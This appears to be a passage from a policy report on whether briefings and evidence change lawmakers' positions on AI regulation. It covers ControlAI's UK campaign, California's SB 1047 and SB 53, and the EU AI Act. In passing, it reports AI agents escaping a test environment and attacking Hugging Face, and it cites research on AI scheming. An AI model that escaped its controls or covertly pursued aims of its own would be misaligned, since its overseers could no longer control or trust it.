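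By their officials' account, the session changed what governments did, and the effect was still there more than a year later. That is stronger evidence for the information view than a count of cosponsors. But the letters were cheap, uncontroversial and likely to bring in money, so few mayors had a reason to refuse. Hjort and colleagues accept that some mayors may have learned only that such letters exist, or been reminded that unpaid taxes were a problem. They also can't rule out that a recommendation without the research would have worked as well.

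In a second experiment, researchers asked 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, how much an early childhood programme would raise test scores in their own town. The researchers then offered the officials the result of a real study and asked again. On average, the officials moved their estimates about 37 per cent of the way towards the first study they saw. An official who expected a gain of 0.2 and read a study that found 0.6 would typically end up at about 0.35.

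Officials' reactions varied widely around the average. About 28 per cent did not change their estimate, and 15 per cent moved away from the study's result. Some of this is rounding, because the officials could answer only in steps of 0.1. They gave larger studies more weight, but not nearly enough. A Colombian study had about eleven times as many participants as a Jamaican one, so under simple assumptions it should get eleven times the weight relative to the reader's earlier belief, but the officials gave it less than twice as much. Legislators briefed on AI risk could make a similar mistake if they gave a handful of anecdotes almost as much weight as a large body of tests.

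Hjort and colleagues found no sign that officials favoured results confirming their beliefs, or that they gave good news about the programme more weight than bad. Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville ran a comparable exercise at a World Bank workshop. Their median participant moved halfway towards a hypothetical study's result. However, participants responded more to good news than to bad, and paid too little attention to how uncertain the result was. If lawmakers responded the same way, evidence that an AI rule works would change their minds more easily than evidence that it doesn't.

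### When evidence meets existing views

Most of the Brazilian officials had no political stake in how well preschool programmes raise test scores, but Danish politicians do have views on whether public or private providers run services better. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Martin Baekgaard and colleagues gave 954 of these politicians information in randomised survey experiments. Their prior attitudes biased how they interpreted it. More evidence strengthened this bias, though the researchers had expected the opposite.

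That is the worst result for the information view, because it implies that a longer briefing can make matters worse, but it doesn't settle the question. Nathan Lee's *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (2022) presented American state and local policymakers with established expert findings on three policy debates. He chose debates where the findings would sometimes challenge Republicans' beliefs and sometimes Democrats'. Policymakers moved their beliefs and preferences towards the evidence whether or not it suited their side.

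The Danish politicians had to work out what the data showed, so they could see what they wanted to see, whereas Lee told his policymakers what experts had concluded. If this explains why the results differed, a briefing on AI should state the finding plainly before presenting any tables. Such a briefing would help only where experts agree on the finding. Both studies were surveys, in which changing one's mind has no political consequences, so they are better evidence about beliefs than about votes.

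Politicians may not look at the evidence they are offered. In two field experiments, Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter (2021) offered 2,346 American legislators an online dashboard of opinion in their own districts. Only 11 per cent opened it, and those who did were no more accurate about their constituents' views. By contrast, almost every legislator Zelizer approached in person agreed to see him. This may be partly because he was already working in the building, but the difference suggests that sending a link is a poor way to reach busy people.

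Polls showing that voters want AI rules will do little good unless legislators read and believe them. An earlier experiment by Daniel Butler and David Nickerson (2011) was more encouraging. They gave some New Mexico legislators poll results from their own districts on a spending proposal about to come to a vote, and those legislators were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. Perhaps a single figure about an upcoming vote was more useful to them than a dashboard covering many issues.

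Members of Congress have also taken part in a trial, but it did not measure whether they changed sides. In *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (2021), Max Crowley and colleagues randomly chose congressional offices to work with researchers. Those offices introduced more bills that used research language. This fits Hall and Deardorff's idea that experts mainly help legislators do work they already wanted to do. Citing research may make a bill better, but the bill still needs votes from members who did not help write it.

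### From veterans' bills to AI safety rules

The experiments mostly exclude the people and decisions that matter most for an AI agreement, partly on purpose. For ethical reasons, Zelizer chose only issues with broad support from both parties, so that he was unlikely to alter a contested policy. He also left out party leaders. Camp and colleagues excluded leaders in the Northeastern state too, in one case because their lobbyist had to be sure of reaching them and could not leave that to random assignment, presumably because the leaders' consent mattered. Researchers can randomise access to ordinary members because no bill depends on any one of them.

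More cosponsors also don't necessarily mean more votes. Suppose 45 of 100 legislators would vote for an AI safety bill and 10 of them have cosponsored it. Briefings add five cosponsors, about the effect Zelizer found. If all five come from the 35 others who already supported the bill, it still has 45 votes and fails. The new cosponsors might still help by persuading leaders to schedule a vote.

Even popular bills can fail because of their cost. One of the veterans' bills would have let students in military training take extra courses without losing a state scholarship. It was hard to oppose, but it would have cost the state more than $200,000 a year, which Zelizer thinks is probably why it failed. An AI safety law can cost companies far more, and those companies can lobby against it. Zelizer also doubts that a one-page report would change a US senator's mind on a subject as prominent as healthcare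 reform.

Lawmakers may be more open to evidence on a subject as new as AI, but the information used in the experiments was fairly easy to trust. The veterans' reports took their cost estimates from the legislature's own fiscal office, and the Brazilian session could cite several randomised trials. Nobody can run a randomised trial of an AI treaty, and experts disagree widely about the risks it would address. None of the field experiments gave politicians conflicting expert estimates, which a lawmaker who asks about AI is likely to get. One experiment emailed American state legislators about AI policy, but it measured their engagement with the message, not their votes.

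Because every veto player must agree, modest effects on individual players compound, but one player who is likely to refuse can still keep an agreement's chance low. Suppose four veto players each have an even chance of accepting an AI agreement and decide independently. The agreement then has a 6 per cent chance of passing. If good information raised each player's chance by 10 points, about the effect of the Brazilian session on mayors who attended, the agreement's chance would double to 13 per cent. But if one of the four had only a 5 per cent chance of accepting and ignored the information, the agreement's chance would rise from 0.6 to just 1.1 per cent.

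## What happened when lawmakers were briefed on AI risk

The best-designed study of how lawmakers respond to information about AI is a field experiment from late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. They registered their plan in advance, so they could not choose the most favorable outcome after seeing the results.

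Each office received one of six emails, chosen at random. Some emails gave neutral facts about AI, some told a story, and the rest only described the think tank. Some stressed economic and geopolitical competition, and others social and ethical effects. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar that December.

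Compared with the plain description of the think tank, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories raised it by 34 per cent. These are relative increases, so if 5 in 100 offices responded to the plain description (an invented figure), 6.4 would respond to expert information and 6.7 to a story.

The experiment counted clicking a link, registering for the webinar, or attending it as engagement. It therefore measured only attention, the first of the five steps from exposure to agreement. A legislator may open a fact sheet to find arguments against a rule. Still, the result supports one part of the information view, that at least some offices will take up facts about a new technical subject when offered them.

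Schiff and Schiff found that the emails about ethics attracted as much interest as the ones about economics, regardless of the legislator's party. Legislatures with more staff and resources engaged more, as did states that had not yet passed laws on AI. Schiff and Schiff point out that the legislatures that most need outside information may be the least able to use it.

### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

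In the UK, ControlAI staff met lawmakers in person and asked them for public support, though they did not assign the briefings at random. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes meetings with more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, a similar share sat in the House of Lords, and the rest were members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. García Martínez estimated that 80 to 85 per cent were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of chatbots.

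García Martínez recommends opening with a 2023 statement in which Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. She would hand over the list of signatories and briefly describe the best-known ones. She could then explain that developers train AI systems on data instead of programming them line by line, and so can't fully explain how they work. As evidence that people might lose control of AI, she suggests citing a study of scheming, which is when an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend.

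Some of the material had little to do with AI itself. She used a YouGov poll, run with ControlAI, in which 87 per cent of UK respondents wanted developers to prove their systems are safe before release. She also took press articles to meetings and compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which must meet safety standards before people use them.

ControlAI then asked the parliamentarians to sign a statement. The statement notes that prominent people have said "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It claims that specialised AI brings benefits but superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. It says the UK can have the benefits and limit the risks by keeping its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

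The statement was politically awkward to sign because it used the word "extinction", and staffers and MPs had warned ControlAI that nobody would put their name to that. But its policy content was easy to accept, because the only policy in it was one the government had already promised. A parliamentarian could sign it and favour almost any rule, from compulsory testing to a ban. On the earlier scale from 0 to 10, a signature shows that a player wants something above the status quo, but not how far above.

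By May 2025, one in three lawmakers who had met García Martínez had signed. A later assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, by lgonza and a co-author, covers the campaign up to 5 May 2026. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI, and they declare this as a possible conflict of interest. They report 125 signatories after more than 160 meetings. Of the signatories, 32 sat in devolved legislatures and 93 at Westminster. The Westminster group was split almost equally between the two houses, so about 46 MPs, or 7 per cent of the Commons, had signed.

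The assessment also gives a conversion rate of 48.5 per cent, which is the share of politicians who signed after a meeting, excluding those who already supported the campaign or signed without a meeting. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so roughly 47 of the 125 supporters probably signed without being persuaded in a meeting. Some signed by email, and others in person before their meeting began.

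The share of those briefed who signed seems to have risen over time. If a third of the first 70 people signed, that is about 23 signatures, which leaves about 55 from the next 90 meetings, or 61 per cent. This estimate is rough because the two reports may not count meetings in the same way. The rise fits García Martínez's account, in which support grew steadily up to 40 or 50 signatories and then more quickly, as supporters introduced their colleagues. But people introduced by a colleague may also have been easier to convince.

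### From signatures to a bill

Some supporters did more than sign. In January 2026, the House of Lords held two debates on the threat from superintelligence, one of them specifically on an international moratorium. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026), a copy of the parliamentary record, quotes a peer who urged the government to recognise an extinction threat and seek an international ban. The following month, the Labour peer Hunt argued in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that Britain should lead an international pause. He named ControlAI among the organisations behind an earlier call for a ban.

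Ministers hardly changed their answers over this period. In November 2025, a minister said there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence and that the UK already regulated AI (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The minister who replied to the January debate also spoke of "considerable debate" and described the government's research on keeping AI under control (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 3rd February 2026* (2026) records Lord Leong using the same phrase in reply to Baroness Berger, who later became a leading voice in the campaign.

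The first attempt to change the law came on 18 March 2026, when the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with ControlAI's help, proposed an amendment known as NC12 to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency likely to cause large-scale harm. The minister would also have to report on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence. By lgonza's count, the amendment had 11 co-sponsors from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru. At least two of them had signed ControlAI's statement.

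By early May the Commons had not considered the amendment. The cybersecurity bill has since reached the Lords, where peers have proposed similar shutdown powers, which suggests that the Commons did not add the amendment. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), an article for business readers, reports that the government has publicly rejected the idea. The Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing AI elsewhere. Peers can still press their amendments, but without the government's support a shutdown power is unlikely to become law soon.

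Alex Sobel introduced a much stricter measure, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, on 8 September 2026. ControlAI drafted it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The bill would prohibit AI systems that can seriously damage national security because they can overcome or evade the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. The draft text, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would also make it a crime to use AI to automate AI research. Individuals could go to prison for life, and companies could pay up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The government would also have to work towards an international ban.

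Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill and to pursue an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency next year. They included 15 former ministers (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). By May, the campaign had persuaded 93 MPs and peers to sign the milder statement. It isn't surprising that fewer signed a letter supporting a ban.

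The government has said the bill is not the right approach. The bill's second reading, its first full debate, is due on 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes the bill as unlikely to get much further, because bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support. But Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that the government is "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks.

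Measured against the five steps, the campaign has produced many stated positions but no law. The government, in effect Britain's only veto player, still refuses to back one. ControlAI has briefed the prime minister's office, but it has mostly met backbench MPs and peers, who can make refusal politically harder but can seldom pass a law against the government's wishes. Over roughly the same period, AI companies met ministers far more often than ControlAI did.

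### Canada and the United States

ControlAI has used the same method with fewer staff in other countries. In Canada, one staff member met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. Andrea Miotti (2026) of ControlAI credits this work with prompting a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk, where he testified alongside other advocates and researchers. The hearings put evidence before many more lawmakers and on the public record, but a committee can hold a hearing without agreeing with the witnesses.

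In the United States, the equivalent of slightly more than one full-time worker briefed 18 members of Congress, as well as staff at more than 90 offices, over a similar period. ControlAI now reports over 100 briefings of members and their staff since mid-2025, so most of the people it met were probably advisers, who can't vote on legislation. ControlAI has also helped people send more than 195,000 messages to their elected officials.

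On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until safety rules are in place, and create a federal Department of AI. The bill has long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). A few weeks earlier, ControlAI had been sharing a draft ban with offices in both parties, but that alone does not show that briefings led to the bill.

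The evidence linking ControlAI's briefings to the Sanders bill is weak. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* describes ControlAI's draft as a ban on superintelligence that lets other AI development continue, whereas the Sanders bill would also pause advanced AI. Sanders had already proposed a moratorium on AI data centres, which ControlAI does not support. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that his office justified the bill by pointing to AI systems that had escaped their developers' controls. ControlAI may still have helped with the bill's details or with finding support for it.

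### How much of the support the briefings caused

The campaign in Britain had no control group, so nobody knows how many of the 125 signatories would have supported AI rules anyway. The conversion rate doesn't show this either, because lawmakers who accept a meeting are not a random sample of Parliament.

Suppose a campaign writes to 1,000 legislators, of whom 100 already worry about AI and would sign a statement if asked. Eighty of those 100 accept a meeting, as do 80 of the other 900. If only the worried legislators sign, the campaign will report that half of the people it briefed became supporters, even though the briefings changed nobody's mind.

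Selection probably doesn't explain everything. García Martínez started without contacts in Parliament and found that approaching people cold worked better than seeking out only those with a known interest in AI. Most of the people she met knew too little about AI to have had a firm opinion on whether it could cause extinction. But some may already have wanted tighter control of technology companies, and without a record of their earlier views, there is no way to tell which ones did.

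Parliamentarians also heard about AI from ControlAI's British subscribers, who had sent more than 10,000 emails by May 2026. lgonza estimates that these emails directly produced only 5 to 10 signatures. They may also have helped indirectly, because an MP who had heard from worried constituents might accept a briefing more readily or see less political risk in signing.

The MP who opened a December 2025 debate on AI safety thanked two people from PauseAI, another campaign group, for help in preparing (Parallel Parliament, *Wednesday 10th December 2025*, 2025). In June 2026, Lord McNally said that the briefings he and a colleague had received on a Lords committee seemed to come "from two directions", one of which was the tech sector (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 4th June 2026*, 2026).

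García Martínez herself credits some of the change to events, including the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that AI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. Alex Sobel called these incidents an "early warning shot" in an article that month. They can't explain the 125 signatures, which ControlAI already had in May, but they are a serious rival explanation for the September bill and letter.

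He had already proposed the shutdown amendment in March, so his interest in the subject predated the summer's incidents. One plausible explanation is that the briefings gave a few lawmakers a policy to propose, and others paid attention to it because of the incidents. That would resemble Haas's theory that a crisis makes leaders more willing to use expert advice. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that the new prime minister had also given his AI minister a place at cabinet meetings. The government's attention to AI may therefore have had other causes as well.

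### Whether the campaign was unusually fast

lgonza and the co-author take a different approach, comparing ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. They conclude that its recruitment was among the fastest and cheapest they found. They chose the campaigns themselves and rated how hard each one's request was, and ControlAI had a chance to comment on their draft. They published the figures, however, which allows others to do the comparison differently.

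Three of the other campaigns are useful comparisons because they counted named MPs. Zero Hour is campaigning for a climate and nature bill, the People's Pledge campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaigned for a climate law.

| Campaign | Supporters counted | Duration | Supporters a month | MPs a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 7.8 | about 2.9 |
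| Zero Hour | 246 | about 66 months | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | about 12 months | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| The Big Ask | 412 | 42 months | 9.8 | 9.8 |

ControlAI leads Zero Hour only when peers and members of devolved legislatures are counted, and the other two campaigns recruited MPs more than twice as fast as ControlAI. MPs are the better measure because the Commons has the final say on most British laws.

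The comparison is also unfair to ControlAI in some respects. Polls showed 61 per cent support for a referendum before the People's Pledge began, and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs for the Big Ask. MPs supported the Big Ask by signing a parliamentary motion, which commits them to little. ControlAI had about three people working with parliamentarians, most of whom had never considered the danger it was raising. Its progress was impressive for a small group, but speed alone doesn't show that the briefings caused it or that the signatories will vote accordingly.

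### The influence of names

Even if the briefings did win support, technical information may not have been the reason. García Martínez says that, as an advocate, she could not convince parliamentarians on her own authority that AI could cause extinction; she would have to prove it. When she showed them who had signed the 2023 statement, they could see that Nobel laureates and company heads took the risk seriously, and some would remark that even Bill Gates was on the list.

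In Milner and Rosendorff's terms, this is an endorsement. It helps a group known to want a ban, because parliamentarians have more reason to trust people whose interests differ from the group's.

Some parliamentarians questioned the company heads' motives and suggested that they were exaggerating how powerful AI was in order to attract investors. García Martínez would answer that the scientist Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in company shares to speak out. He was arguing that a warning is more credible when people give something up to make it. Again, this gave lawmakers a reason to trust certain people but didn't explain how an AI system might escape control.

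She also advises against briefings full of technical detail, which people may find convincing at the time but soon forget. Parliamentarians need an argument they can repeat when a journalist or constituent asks why they support the campaign. That may be sensible for a campaigner, but it makes the briefings a weak test of whether technical information changes minds. The polls and press articles could also have influenced MPs by convincing them that voters cared about the issue.

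Some technical content clearly surprised people, such as the fact that nobody programs AI systems to deceive their users. A short explanation may also have removed mistaken reasons for complacency. One parliamentarian, for example, said that a company's board would stop it from building something dangerous. Correcting a belief about company boards could matter as much as explaining how AI works, but the campaign's records don't show which corrections came before each signature.

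### Live demonstrations

CivAI, a nonprofit founded by two software engineers, comes closer to providing technical information alone. It shows officials what AI tools can do without asking them to support a particular policy. *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*, a May 2025 Pluribus News article, describes a demonstration for legislative staff in Sacramento, California. CivAI used publicly available tools and personal details from sources such as LinkedIn to create fraudulent emails, embarrassing fake images and false news stories about real people.

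California State Assembly member Josh Lowenthal let CivAI imitate his face and voice. He found the copies "strikingly accurate" and said the presentation was a wake-up call about how far regulation had fallen behind. CivAI has also presented to federal standards officials, a group of legislators from several states, and police officers, and it testified before a Texas House committee. An Arizona official who used its training tool with election staff said many more people told him they now understood the problem.

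A fake of the viewer's own voice is easy to understand, and the viewer doesn't have to trust a campaigner's sources. But Lowenthal was a technology entrepreneur who already sat on the committee responsible for privacy, so his reaction is weak evidence of how sceptics would respond. Nobody reported what the audiences believed beforehand or how they later voted. Many states had already passed laws against deepfakes, and a legislator alarmed by a fake video may support another such law without supporting limits on frontier AI. CivAI has since added a demonstration of how AI could contribute to biological attacks, which is closer to the dangers that an AI safety agreement would address.

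### A trial with votes as the outcome

A campaign could measure the effect of its briefings by randomizing their order. It would list the legislators willing to meet, brief a random half immediately and brief the rest later. Before the later briefings, someone independent of the campaign would compare how the two groups had voted on AI bills. This would remove the selection problem because both groups would have agreed to meet. News, incidents and most messages from constituents would affect both groups alike.

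Delaying briefings for some legislators need not slow the campaign. ControlAI held about ten meetings a month in Britain, and at that rate it would need more than five years to meet all 650 MPs, so most have to wait anyway. The campaign would lose some freedom to follow up a supporter's introduction or to see an important committee member first, but it could reserve some meetings for those people and leave them out of the comparison.

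A test of whether briefings lead legislators to sign would need few participants. Suppose 200 legislators agree to meet, 100 of them get an early briefing, and 48.5 per cent of those sign, compared with 10 per cent of the 100 still waiting. The gap would be more than six times its standard error, far too large to put down to chance. If the waiting group's rate were 40 per cent instead, most of the campaign's apparent success would have had causes other than the briefings.

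Effects on votes would be harder to detect because they are likely to be smaller. Suppose 20 per cent of legislators would vote for a strict AI bill without a briefing and 25 per cent would after one, a rise about the size of the effect Zelizer found on cosponsorship. A trial with 100 legislators in each group would probably miss it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 1,100 in each group, or 2,200 in total, which is more than three times the membership of the House of Commons. The roughly 7,300 American state legislators would be enough if researchers compared members of the same chamber voting on the same bill.

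To find out whether technical content matters, the researchers would also have to vary the briefing. One version could present test results and explain how AI systems fail, without mentioning any famous supporters. Another could present those supporters' endorsements with almost no technical detail. Short private questionnaires before and after the briefing would show whether legislators had changed their beliefs, their willingness to speak publicly, or both. Each extra version would need more participants, so a first trial should probably compare only these two versions and a group that receives no briefing.

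Support can spread from briefed legislators to those still waiting for a briefing, so researchers could randomise close colleagues as a group, or brief everybody in some state legislatures and nobody in others. They should also record party instructions before each vote.

A trial of ordinary lawmakers can't show how to persuade a particular prime minister or Senate leader, but it could test whether briefings prepare lawmakers to act when something goes wrong. If another serious AI incident happened halfway through the trial, all the participants would hear about it, and researchers could check whether those already briefed were more likely to vote for new rules.

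## Whether evidence changed the fate of AI laws in California, Brussels and Washington

Nobody has yet run such a trial, but governments have made enough decisions on AI laws to allow a rougher test. When a veto player rejects one bill and accepts a later one, either the player or the bill has changed. In the first example, the player with an ideal point of 3 accepted anything between 1 and 5 on the scale of strictness. That player would veto a bill at 7 and sign one at 4 a year later without having learned anything. If evidence had changed the player's mind, the player should accept a bill close to the original 7.

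### A veto, an expert report and a milder law

California legislators "overwhelmingly passed" SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill on the largest AI models (Michigan Public, 2024), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The legislature could have overridden him with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it has not overridden a governor for more than four decades.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and said that safety protocols must be adopted, but he objected to how the bill worked. He objected that it selected models by their cost and the computing power used to train them, so it could miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous. It also applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. In terms of the earlier decision rule, he accepted that *p* × *H*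 was large but doubted *a*, the share of the harm that the bill would avert, and worried about *c*, the damage it would do to innovation.

Newsom then asked a group of academics, led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, to study how the state should regulate frontier AI. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and report incidents, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that outsiders assess the risks. Wiener expanded his new bill, SB 53, along these lines, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

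| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | developers of models that cost over $100 million and take over 10^26 operations to train | developers of models that take over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | write one, disclose it and follow it | write one, publish it and follow it |
| Outside testing | a yearly audit by a third party | none required |
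| Release of a dangerous model | banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | no ban |
| Emergency shutdown | developers must be able to shut models down | no such duty |
| Liability | the attorney general could sue over harm or imminent threats | fines for breaking the law's own duties, up to $1 million per violation |
| Incident reports | within 72 hours | usually within 15 days |
| Whistleblowers | protected | protected |

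The bill clearly changed between SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, and SB 53. SB 53 requires no outside audits, imposes no shutdown duty and does not ban the release of dangerous models. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have held developers liable if models they controlled caused harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). SB 53's civil penalties are for failing to comply with the law itself, according to a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Both bills require a safety plan. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the vetoed bill's safeguards mostly came down to having a policy, disclosing it and following it.

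SB 53 barely differs from SB 1047 on the points that Newsom had criticised. It still selects models by computing power, and its revenue test exempts smaller developers from most of its duties, so it could miss a small but dangerous model just as easily. It also doesn't distinguish high-risk uses from others. Newsom's stated objections therefore can't explain why he vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. A better explanation is that SB 53 requires much less of developers, several of which had fought SB 1047.

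The expert report may still have influenced the law. In *SB 53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) called it a roadmap and said that the law built on it. He had reason to credit a report he had commissioned, so a better test is which of its recommendations became law. The law adopted those on disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but it did not make outside assessment compulsory, which would have cost developers more and which many of them opposed in 2024. The report seems to have supplied the options, and political bargaining then determined which became law.

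The report was still useful to both men. It gave Newsom the scientific basis he had asked for, and it gave Wiener a proposal that Newsom could hardly dismiss as unscientific. It could have done both without changing Newsom's view of the danger. The law also depended on Congress, which nearly stopped states from enforcing such laws that summer. Lima-Strong (2025) noted in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* that when Newsom signed SB 53, it still faced the threat of federal preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws.

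SB 53 was also meant to produce evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Ziosi, Cuéllar and others, describes an evidence dilemma in which acting early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 trusts companies to manage their risks and disclose how they do it, and lets state bodies check what they say. But it requires companies to report only incidents that involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk coming true. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that advocates want a lower threshold, to cover incidents like the hacks by AI agents in 2026. Those hacks did the most to reopen the debate, but SB 53 largely doesn't require companies to report incidents of that kind.

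### Newsom returns to what he vetoed

In September 2026 the governor ordered state agencies to work out how to require outside evaluators inside AI companies, independent checks of their safety plans, and a "kill switch" for shutting down a model in an emergency. SB 1047 had included outside audits and a kill switch.

Evidence probably contributed to Newsom's order. The order followed the attack on Hugging Face and asked for a wider definition of reportable incidents that would include such losses of control, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The attack gave Newsom the kind of empirical evidence he had asked for in 2024. If he meant what he wrote in the veto message, he should have changed his mind after the attack.

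However, the politics changed at the same time. Newsom is likely to run for president in 2028, and Ya Libnan's *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, describes other prominent Democrats taking positions on AI in the same week. OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed two auditing bills he had just signed, and his position on a kill switch matched what the leading companies were already working towards. On the interest view, *k* was falling while *p* was rising, and nothing in the public record separates their effects.

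In 2024 Newsom had asked experts what the state should do, but his 2026 order already listed the measures he had in mind and gave a panel two months to advise on them. The four experts went beyond that list, though Haas's critics would say that he wanted them to justify a decision he had already made. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they also proposed letting the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. They suggested that the state consider assigning auditors itself, so that companies could no longer choose who evaluates them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Experts can apparently have a large say in what a governor proposes once he has decided to act.

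None of this is law yet. The recommendations CalMatters lists don't include SB 1047's liability terms. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so he won't have to decide whether to sign the resulting bills. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with the legislature from January to carry out the recommendations, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Newsom has taken a public position, the third of the five steps from exposure to agreement, which was easier for him than signing SB 1047, as he refused to do in 2024.

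### How Brussels got past France, Germany and Italy

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act regulated uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. After ChatGPT came out, the European Parliament added duties for foundation models, the large general models that companies build other products on. In November 2023, a few weeks before the final talks, France, Germany and Italy objected. In a joint paper, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", without sanctions at first.

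Germany, France and Italy could not quite block the law by themselves. They had about 47 per cent of the EU's population, more than enough to keep the Council from reaching the required 65 per cent, but a blocking minority must also include at least four states. They needed one more ally, which would not have been hard to find. France and Italy alone had only about 28 per cent and would have needed at least two more states with another 7 per cent between them. Germany's consent therefore mattered more than Italy's to anyone trying to save the law.

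Both sides made technical arguments. The three governments said the risk came from how people used AI, so the law should regulate uses and leave models alone. Supporters of binding duties replied that a small company can't inspect or repair a model it gets from a large developer. Every product built on a model may inherit its dangerous flaws, and only the developer can fix them at the source. This is an argument about *a*, since a rule aimed at the wrong company averts little harm. AI researchers made similar points in open letters to the governments.

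The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 that put binding duties on model developers, so the supporters prevailed in principle. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data. Stricter duties, including tests for dangerous behaviour and reports of serious incidents, apply only to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. At the time, probably only a few American models had passed that threshold, and models from France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha were below it. Developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply, which kept part of what the three governments had wanted.

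Technical knowledge helped in an unexpected way, by giving the negotiators a measure, computing power, that separated the largest models from the rest. The strict duties could then fall mainly on foreign companies. A government that wanted to protect a national champion could accept this even if it was no more convinced of the danger than it had been in November, so the proposal had in effect moved into the win set.

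President Macron did not sound persuaded when he complained, days after the deal, that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. Yet all 27 governments approved the text in February 2024. The June elections to the European Parliament were close, and failure could have delayed the law by months or ended it. Governments had also won wider exceptions for police and national security in the same talks, which may have made the rules on models easier to accept. The talks were private, so it isn't possible to say how much each of these mattered, but the final terms look more like the result of bargaining than of governments changing their minds.

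### A vote of 99 to 1 in the Senate

The clearest vote on AI in Washington so far was about whether states could enforce their own AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a large tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of these laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this moratorium from the bill.

At least one legislator changed her position because of new information, though the information was about the bill and not AI. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the House bill but later said she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted against the bill if she had. She already cared about states' rights, so learning about the moratorium was enough to reverse her position. This is close to what the information view predicts, although a colleague who had read the clause could have told her about it without knowing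 anything about AI.

The Senate's margin overstates how many senators opposed the moratorium. Republicans held 53 seats, so if all 47 Democrats and allied independents wanted to remove it, only four Republicans had to join them. Senator Marsha Blackburn first negotiated a weaker version with Senator Ted Cruz, then abandoned it and moved to strike the clause. Her state, Tennessee, had a law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices, and many Republican governors and attorneys general wanted to keep their powers. Once the result was clear, the moratorium's supporters had little to gain from losing in public, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

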